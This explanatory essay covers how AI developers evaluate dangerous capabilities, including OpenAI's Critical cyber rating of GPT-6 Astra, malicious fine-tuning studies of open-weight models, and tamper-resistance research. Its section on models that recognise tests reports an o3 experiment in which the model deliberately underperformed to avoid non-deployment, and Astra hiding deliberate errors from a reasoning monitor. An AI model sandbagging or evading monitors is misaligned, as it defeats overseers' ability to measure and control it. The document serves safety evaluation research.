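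Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached consequences to capability thresholds more mechanically. A model needed a full assessment if it represented a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. If Anthropic could not show that the model was below a threshold, the next set of protections applied, including red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level on this basis in May 2025, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

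Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, crossing a capability threshold no longer automatically triggers a fixed set of requirements. Besides making recommendations for the industry, the company now publishes periodic risk reports in which it argues how dangerous its own models are and how well its protections work. These reports give outsiders more of the reasoning than a level number does, but it's harder to predict which result would oblige Anthropic to run which test.

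The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The company sets an alert threshold below each level on its early-warning tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the first cyber level but not the level itself, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its mitigations. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before external release. For automated AI research levels, it also reviews one before large internal deployments.

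The alert threshold is useful to anyone planning tests because it gives them time to prepare. Serious expert testing takes weeks to arrange, and a developer that waits until a model has clearly crossed a capability threshold will have to arrange it when the product is already finished.

### From a cheap test to a rating

OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow in detail because OpenAI publishes both the rules and the scores. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It also applies when a change in how people can access an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the earlier assessment out of date.

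The first step is a set of automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. For the High tier in biology there are four, all about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Warning score | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
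| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The warning scores come from human experts. For the know-how test, the warning score is the score of the experts' most common answers. For each of the other three tests, it is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves.

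The know-how test has 60 questions, so Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers. Astra declined to fully answer about 16 others. Counting all of those as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities, excludes refused questions from its own scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction raises Astra's score from well below the 80% warning score to above it.

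Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests. OpenAI treated its capability as High as a precaution, but noted that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

When a score comes near a threshold, or the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, OpenAI moves on to what it calls deep dives. These can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. At this stage, testers should also try to bring out more of the model's capability by using its highest settings, the best available tools and a version that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI matches this effort to the access it expects users to have, so testers fine-tune the model if its weights will be public.

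A version trained to refuse nothing isn't always more capable than the ordinary model. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the version without refusals scored 0.45. The extra training that removes refusals may itself weaken the model somewhat. On the protein test, OpenAI reports the higher score, which is the safer choice for rating capability.

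Expert judgement affects the assessment well before the final decision. For three of its four current tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI set the warning scores after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls these scores preliminary. Astra scored below the warning score on all four tests. The margins were often wide (on the coronavirus test, Astra scored 0.42 and the warning score was 0.75), so a moderate error in the warning scores would not have changed the result.

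The evidence often doesn't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the decision then depends on the developer's rule for cases where it cannot rule this out. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence that they had. The reasoning is that leaving out needed safeguards can do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would do harm C, missing safeguards would do harm H, and the probability that the model is over the threshold is p. Precaution is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C. If H is a hundred times C, a probability just over 1% is enough.

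A developer that rates a model High by default has less reason to find out exactly what the model can do, but the people who design attacks on its safeguards need that information. The developer also still has to assess the model against the next tier, because it may actually be Critical.

### How GPT‑6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI used the rule on 7 August 2026. The night before, it had concluded from evaluations over the previous few days and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI paused the internal work that fell short of its new security rules, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and arranged for government agencies and outside organisations to test it.

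Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI looked for firmer evidence, but some of its older tests could no longer provide it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Astra also showed signs of having seen some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in.

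OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have recalled from its training data.

The table shows how Astra compared with Sol on four other tests. The security company Irregular ran the last two.

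| Test | Task | Astra | GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, with four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack from start to finish, at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

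A large improvement over Sol does not by itself make a model Critical, because the threshold concerns hardened systems and work without human help. The evidence that best matched those conditions came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a widely used browser's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of Astra working on parts of the job). The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

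OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, it released the model with new safeguards and limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected users.

The case for the rating is good but has a gap. The first criterion refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes complete attacks on two. Irregular's testers saw Astra exploit new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but they saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These results may differ from OpenAI's because the teams allowed different amounts of time and different tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, and that Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Medium too. Difficulty labels based on what people find hard are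 evidently only a rough guide to what models find hard.

On a strict reading, then, OpenAI had shown that Astra could do this to some hardened systems, and inferred the rest. I still think the rating was correct, because a model that can break a current browser and an operating system unaided in under two days can probably break others, and waiting for more examples would have delayed the stronger safeguards.

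OpenAI's response to the rating is more open to question. Version 2 of its framework called for the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when the new controls became adequate, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also preparing a new version of the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

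### The UK institute's network

UK AISI's December report on Zero Energy, a cyber range, gave the rating some outside support. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed good security practice and, unlike the designers of The Last Ones, did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs and GPT‑6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for GPT‑6.2 Astra was $168. Both models did original security research to solve the test, and UK AISI thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both.

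Three conditions affect what the result means. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for a test of capability. The range had no active defenders to detect the intrusion or remove the model. At a real company, defenders might stop an attack that takes five hours and generates a lot of suspicious activity. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. The runs therefore show that the models can take over a hardened network from a fairly good starting position, but not how often they could reach that position themselves.

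These conditions make Zero Energy better evidence about attacking a network than about avoiding detection. It still covers most of OpenAI's second criterion, which describes attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. However, the result came three months after Astra's release, too late to inform the rating, though it could still confirm it.

### Weak elicitation and worn-out tests

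Most mistakes in rating a model probably make it look weaker than it is. A model can pass a difficult test by luck or by cheating, but it can fail one for many more reasons.

The simplest way to underestimate a model is to stop testing too early. If OpenAI's experts had limited Astra to 24 hours on the browser, they would have recorded a failure. Token limits work the same way. UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its previous estimate. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. The February estimate assumed a limit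 of 2.5 million tokens per task, and a higher limit could change it.

A misunderstood question can also hide ability. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model was given five proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but was not told how many were right. Astra and its version without refusals both scored 0.0%, although the weaker Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra interpreted the question more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a label left in the test's software.

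Developers respond to weak elicitation by giving models better tools and more time, and by bringing in outside teams who may try other approaches. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model could do, and reassesses as methods improve. It helps planners to record the test's limits next to the score. If the record says "failed within 24 hours and with no internet access", someone can later check that finding with more time or resources.

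Saturated tests cause a different kind of underestimate, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. For Astra, OpenAI dropped two hacking tests that it had used to identify High capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. Those tests can still show that a model belongs in the High tier, but not whether it belongs in the next one.

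The usual remedy is to build harder tests from material no model can have seen. OpenAI's new biology tests use unpublished laboratory data, and its refreshed hacking test uses recent flaws. Such tests are slow to build. Experts spent five months on Zero Energy, and the institute expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on their first attempt. An open-ended task, such as attacking a real browser in a laboratory, stays useful for longer because the software keeps changing and the task has no maximum score. But it requires expensive experts, and its results are hard to compare.

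### Models that recognise tests or hold back

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and test environments are easy to recognise. When UK AISI put an open-source agent inside an isolated test system, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most for tests of what it is inclined to do, which are part of the case for releasing a Critical model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

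One response is to make the test look more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to models, kept each conversation as it was, and had Astra and Sol write the next turn with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The imitation was fairly good. A judge model asked to pick the original from a pair wrongly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

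OpenAI then left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can catch only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

The most worrying cause of a low rating is sandbagging, where the model fails on purpose. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 did this without being told to. It came across a document suggesting that it would not be deployed if it did too well at chemistry, and its reasoning shows it deciding to get questions wrong to stay under 50%.

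OpenAI tested whether it would notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. It told the model to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read the model's reasoning to identify the questions it had deliberately got wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and it caught none of Astra's on a software test. The first layer of the company's regular monitoring, which covers actions as well as reasoning, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on WMDP.

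Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows what it could do, not what it did during its own assessment. OpenAI still concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The problem is worse for multiple-choice tests than for long tasks, because a wrong letter doesn't show whether the model was trying, while someone can read through a failed attack and see where the model stopped trying.

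If testers suspect a model is hiding ability, they can fine-tune it on correct answers, which tends to bring the ability out, or compare it with its predecessor and investigate any score that has dropped. If none of this settles the matter, OpenAI's framework calls for using a conservative upper bound instead of the observed score. In the WMDP experiment, Astra's score fell by 16 percentage points when it was told to hide its ability, which suggests how large the allowance might have to be. Astra stayed under the warning score on only one biology test in the table, and by less than nine points, so an allowance of 16 would put it over.

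## Testing a model whose weights will be published

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to assess the model an attacker will make from them. The attacker can train away refusals, the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans will not apply to the modified model, and nobody can recall it.

Developers should therefore measure worst-case capability, which they can estimate by malicious fine-tuning, retraining the model as an attacker would before an attacker can. They have often used an easier measure, how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers used refusal rates to estimate harm from earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.

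### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make a near-final copy of the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was far below the High tier in that field and a little extra training was unlikely to raise it to that level.

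Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one much further. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The researchers used the in-house system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so their simulated attacker had better tools than nearly any real one.

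The retraining had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering the model's score on a graduate-level science test. The second trained specialist skills separately for each field. In biology, the model practised with a web browser on public and in-house question sets, including exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles where the solver breaks into a program and retrieves a hidden string. The researchers blocked websites that carried solutions and saw no cheating through the browser.

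They compared the result with o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3, one of its closed models, below High in both fields. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a request into harmless pieces. The comparison with o3 helps to show whether the tested model is dangerous in absolute terms, and the comparison with the open-weight models shows what its release would add to what those models already offer.

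The table gives the biology results for the retrained gpt-oss.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
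| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Average of four tests run with SecureBio | Not applicable | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the test of long written answers because it refused every question, while the retrained copy beat the experts. The model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

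OpenAI's main finding is that the retrained gpt-oss model stayed below o3. This fits the company's own tests, where gpt-oss was ahead by one point on one test and behind on the rest. It fits the SecureBio tests less well, because the two models scored about the same on them.

The comparison with the open models is biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to estimate its worst case but did not retrain DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so some of gpt-oss's lead would probably disappear if the others were retrained too. They did include Perplexity's Deep Research, which is apparently DeepSeek R1 with a browser and perhaps some extra training, as a rough guide to what tools could add.

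In cybersecurity, the retraining achieved very little. On professional-level challenges held out of the training, the score rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The first part of the retraining could not help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser hardly helped either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

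Wallace and colleagues then tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it propose several next steps and choose among them. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set if it had about 367 attempts at each challenge. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws can make that many attempts, but one who fails hundreds of times on a live network will probably attract attention.

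OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them, and the findings contributed to its decision to publish. The breakdown of the gains is at least as useful to other developers as this conclusion, because it shows that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, the steps an attacker could most easily copy. If a developer reports separate scores for the released model, the copy without refusals and the copy with specialist training, readers can see how much skill an attacker needs to reach each level.

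Such a study also creates a hazard, since the developer ends up with a model trained for harm. OpenAI did not release the retrained weights and described its procedure only in outline.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI first showed METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model the company had tested the method on. The reviewers then questioned the researchers, and OpenAI considered their advice when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

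OpenAI limited what the reviewers could propose. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent:

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | It corrected a version that had overstated performance and reran every model. |
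| Train on biology data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA | It added protocols in which o3 had planted errors. |
| Show how scores change with more computing power at test time | It published this for one evaluation, by METR's count. |
| State the attacker's computing power, skill and data | It described the attacker in the paper. |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | It published results for a copy with its refusals removed and no specialist training. |
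| State what would make a model High | It explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria. |

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. Only two of the six requests for additional tests were adopted. When a review begins a few weeks before the release decision, there is time to fix a benchmark but hardly enough to add a laboratory study.

The missing criteria are the most serious gap, because the significance of being "below o3" depends on them. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests and missed only on ProtocolQA, so the model used for comparison was itself close to the High threshold. OpenAI treated GPT‑6 Astra as High although it, too, missed only the test on published protocols. The two sets of tests differed, and o3 falls short on the test of unpublished protocols, which Astra passed. Even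 so, an outsider cannot tell from the scores why OpenAI placed Astra in the High tier and o3 below it. OpenAI told METR that it had registered biology and chemistry thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning or the registration procedure.

METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities, whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were sound, or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate company that accidentally makes the model more dangerous. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights.

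METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft and the final paper that related to the missing criteria, saying that drafts are confidential. METR removed it and reports that its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that OpenAI made a serious effort at elicitation, but it is not an independent endorsement of the release.

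### The assessment of Inkling

A year after gpt-oss was released, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells tools for customising models, published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) describes three kinds of testing.

The company first ran three groups of its own tests. One covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and measured both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful behaviour with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three groups.

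Four outside organisations then had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's own rules for the model. Handshake AI, another supplier of data to AI developers, tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

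The last part was a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. Based on all three parts, Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

OpenAI examined two fields in depth and centred its work on malicious fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines covered many more harms and made fine-tuning one of three parts. Thinking Machines was right to include some of the extra harms, since a developer can't add a crisis message to a conversation on somebody else's computer. But a model can treat a distressed teenager badly without any retraining, so tests for this kind of harm need ordinary conversations rather than a simulated attacker.

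OpenAI and Thinking Machines also used outsiders differently. OpenAI asked METR to criticise its method and worked with SecureBio on some of the tests, while Thinking Machines gave its outside testers the model itself. A thorough assessment would use both approaches, because a reviewer of the method is better placed to notice that the developer put too little effort into retraining the model, and a tester with the model can find a harm the developer never considered.

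The two companies also used different baselines. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with a closed model it had already judged to be below its danger threshold. Thinking Machines, whose models were not at the frontier, mainly asked whether Inkling would add to the risk from existing open models. Matching other open-weight models is a modest standard when the leading one gave harmful help on 44% of Scale AI's hacking prompts. Thinking Machines calls a finding of similar risk important but not sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make a harmful ability easier to use. A benchmark score can miss this, because two equally knowledgeable models pose different risks if one is much easier to run and retrain.

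### Which attacker to simulate

The result of malicious fine-tuning depends on which attacker the testers simulate. A weekend hobbyist and a state laboratory would produce different models from the same weights, and readers cannot tell which of these a report covers unless it describes the attacker.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, examined how twelve developers describe attackers in their published safety policies. Magic, a coding-model company, is unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the words, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or hacking. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish strong open-weight models, have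 made few disclosures of this kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker by six attributes before testing begins. Each attribute has four or five tiers, drawn mostly from research on terrorism, weapons programmes and cybersecurity. The last column below gives the tiers for OpenAI's imagined attacker for gpt-oss.

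| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | OpenAI's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing apps | Expands what the field thinks possible | Second-highest tier, able to retrain weights |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Able to collect specialist data, otherwise unspecified |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Unspecified |
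| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Strong training systems, with no laboratory specified |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Second-highest tier, $1 million to $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Unspecified |

Filling in the table shows that OpenAI gives its attacker plenty of money and skill but doesn't say how much time the attacker has, which matters to the conclusion. Zhang asks whether five or 100 attempts at a task better represent what a given attacker can sustain. For gpt-oss, a group with months to spare could make the 367 tries that Wallace and colleagues estimated, but a group with a single evening could not.

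The scale has 12,500 possible combinations, but nobody needs to test more than a few. Its boundaries are set by convention, since an attacker with $51,000 is not noticeably more dangerous than one with $49,000. The scale is mainly useful for comparing developers' assumptions and for preventing a developer from choosing a weak attacker after seeing the results.

Open weights complicate the choice of attacker profile because one person can retrain the model and another can use it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once one skilled person posts such a copy, someone in Zhang's lowest technical tier can download it. Testers should therefore assume a skilled attacker does the retraining, even when the harm they fear comes from novices, and then test how much a novice could do with the retrained model. Testers who assume a single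 low-skilled attacker would wrongly leave the model's refusals in place.

### Whether defences survive tampering

If developers could train a model so that its refusals survived retraining, the most harmful version someone could make from the weights would be much closer to the released version. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. One simulates an attack during safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing afterwards, and another tries to ensure that retraining the model for harmful purposes also damages its general ability.

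The evidence so far is discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Llama 3 with added defences. It tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, because an attacker would also keep adjusting until something worked. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including all five with defences.

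The researchers counted only attacks after which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They found that without such a rule, the count would include some models that comply with harmful requests but are too damaged to give useful help. Readers of a tampering result need both the compliance rate and the test score, because a model with a high compliance rate may be producing nonsense.

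Hossain and colleagues also point out that inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best hold for several hundred when other researchers attack them. The inventors may be honest, but they usually test against the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that two defences built against retraining also failed against simpler methods that involve no retraining, which raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

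This work suggests that a developer should assume someone will remove the model's refusals, and focus on measuring what the model can do without them. Tamper-resistance tests are worth running mainly when the developer wants credit for a defence. In that case, someone who did not build the defence should run them, using several kinds of attack. The TamperBench results concern the models' willingness to comply and give little evidence about their skill, especially as most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters.

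### Whether removed knowledge can come back

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place, whereas removing dangerous material from the training data can prevent the model from learning them. An attacker must then teach the model the missing subject, and testers need to find out how hard that would be.

OpenAI partly tested whether filtering training data makes a model safer with gpt-oss. It had removed hazardous material from the model's early training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they gave both models the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had evidently done little to make the model safer.

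They also suggest, though less securely, the more comforting implication that attackers may gain little by putting biology data back. Halving a dataset leaves the other half for the model to learn from, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of restoring a subject the model has never been trained on. The researchers themselves note that returning the filtered documents might raise the scores.

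Moonshot AI provided a clearer comparison in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a finished base model. Maier (2026), in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

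Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a working copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had to make the program run code of its choosing, with the program's defences switched on, and had three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

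- A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks.
- DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.
- The released K3.1 Pro solved 81%.
- Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

This comparison is useful even though the effect is small, because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. The new training had raised the score by about 57 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain, leaving the model still far above K3's level. The reduction moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do.

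Even the 9.5-point gap may be partly due to chance. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the removal, and a second run could easily give a different gap. The percentages would also fit a test with a multiple of 21 tasks, which would make the result somewhat more reliable.

The scores compare two versions that Moonshot trained, so they do not show whether an attacker could restore what the company removed. To test that, someone would train the released model further on security tasks and record how its score rises with the amount of training. If the score returned to 90.5% after a few days of cheap training, the removal would have delayed attackers very little. If that took anything like Moonshot's original effort, the removal would be a real obstacle. Maier describes no such test. Suitable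 training material is available, since Wallace and colleagues assembled their 264 challenges largely from public contests, although training on them hardly improved gpt-oss. Until someone runs the test, a cautious reader should treat 90.5% as the worst case, though an attacker who specialised the model further might exceed it.

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that attackers may not need to restore anything. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of the published model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, though neither completed the hardest network. It refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking,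 UK tests find* (2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42 and notes that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests.

This result is more informative about the release than Moonshot's 81%, which is hard to interpret on its own. TechInformed reported that in a government test, the earlier K3 failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. A drop of 9.5 points also doesn't show whether the remaining ability is acceptable. Developers that remove data should therefore name the level of ability they want to stay below, preferably on a test that others also run.

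### Where malicious fine-tuning fails

The most common failure is probably that the simulated attacker does not try hard enough. When retraining produces no improvement, the model may have reached its limit or the testers may have trained it badly, and the score is the same either way. OpenAI's cybersecurity result has this weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that the model had only basic tools.

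Two checks would help tell these explanations apart. Testers can apply the same retraining to a model they know can improve, and if that one fails to improve too, the method is at fault. They can also plot the score during training. A score that has been flat for a long time suggests a limit, at least for that method and data, but if it is still rising when the money runs out, the testers stopped too early to find one.

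A worst-case score can also go out of date, because the software used with published weights keeps improving even though the weights do not change. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general clumsiness. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Better software can correct some of this by keeping track of progress and dividing the work among several copies of the model. Attackers can also pair an old open model with a newer one.

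A developer can allow for later progress in tools by leaving a margin between the model's score and the level it considers unacceptable. For gpt-oss, the margin was wide in hacking, where the model could not solve any simulated network without hints. It was much narrower in biology, where the retrained model was close to o3 and o3 was close to the unacceptable level. The same progress in tools would therefore matter more in biology, but describing both results as "below o3" hides this difference.

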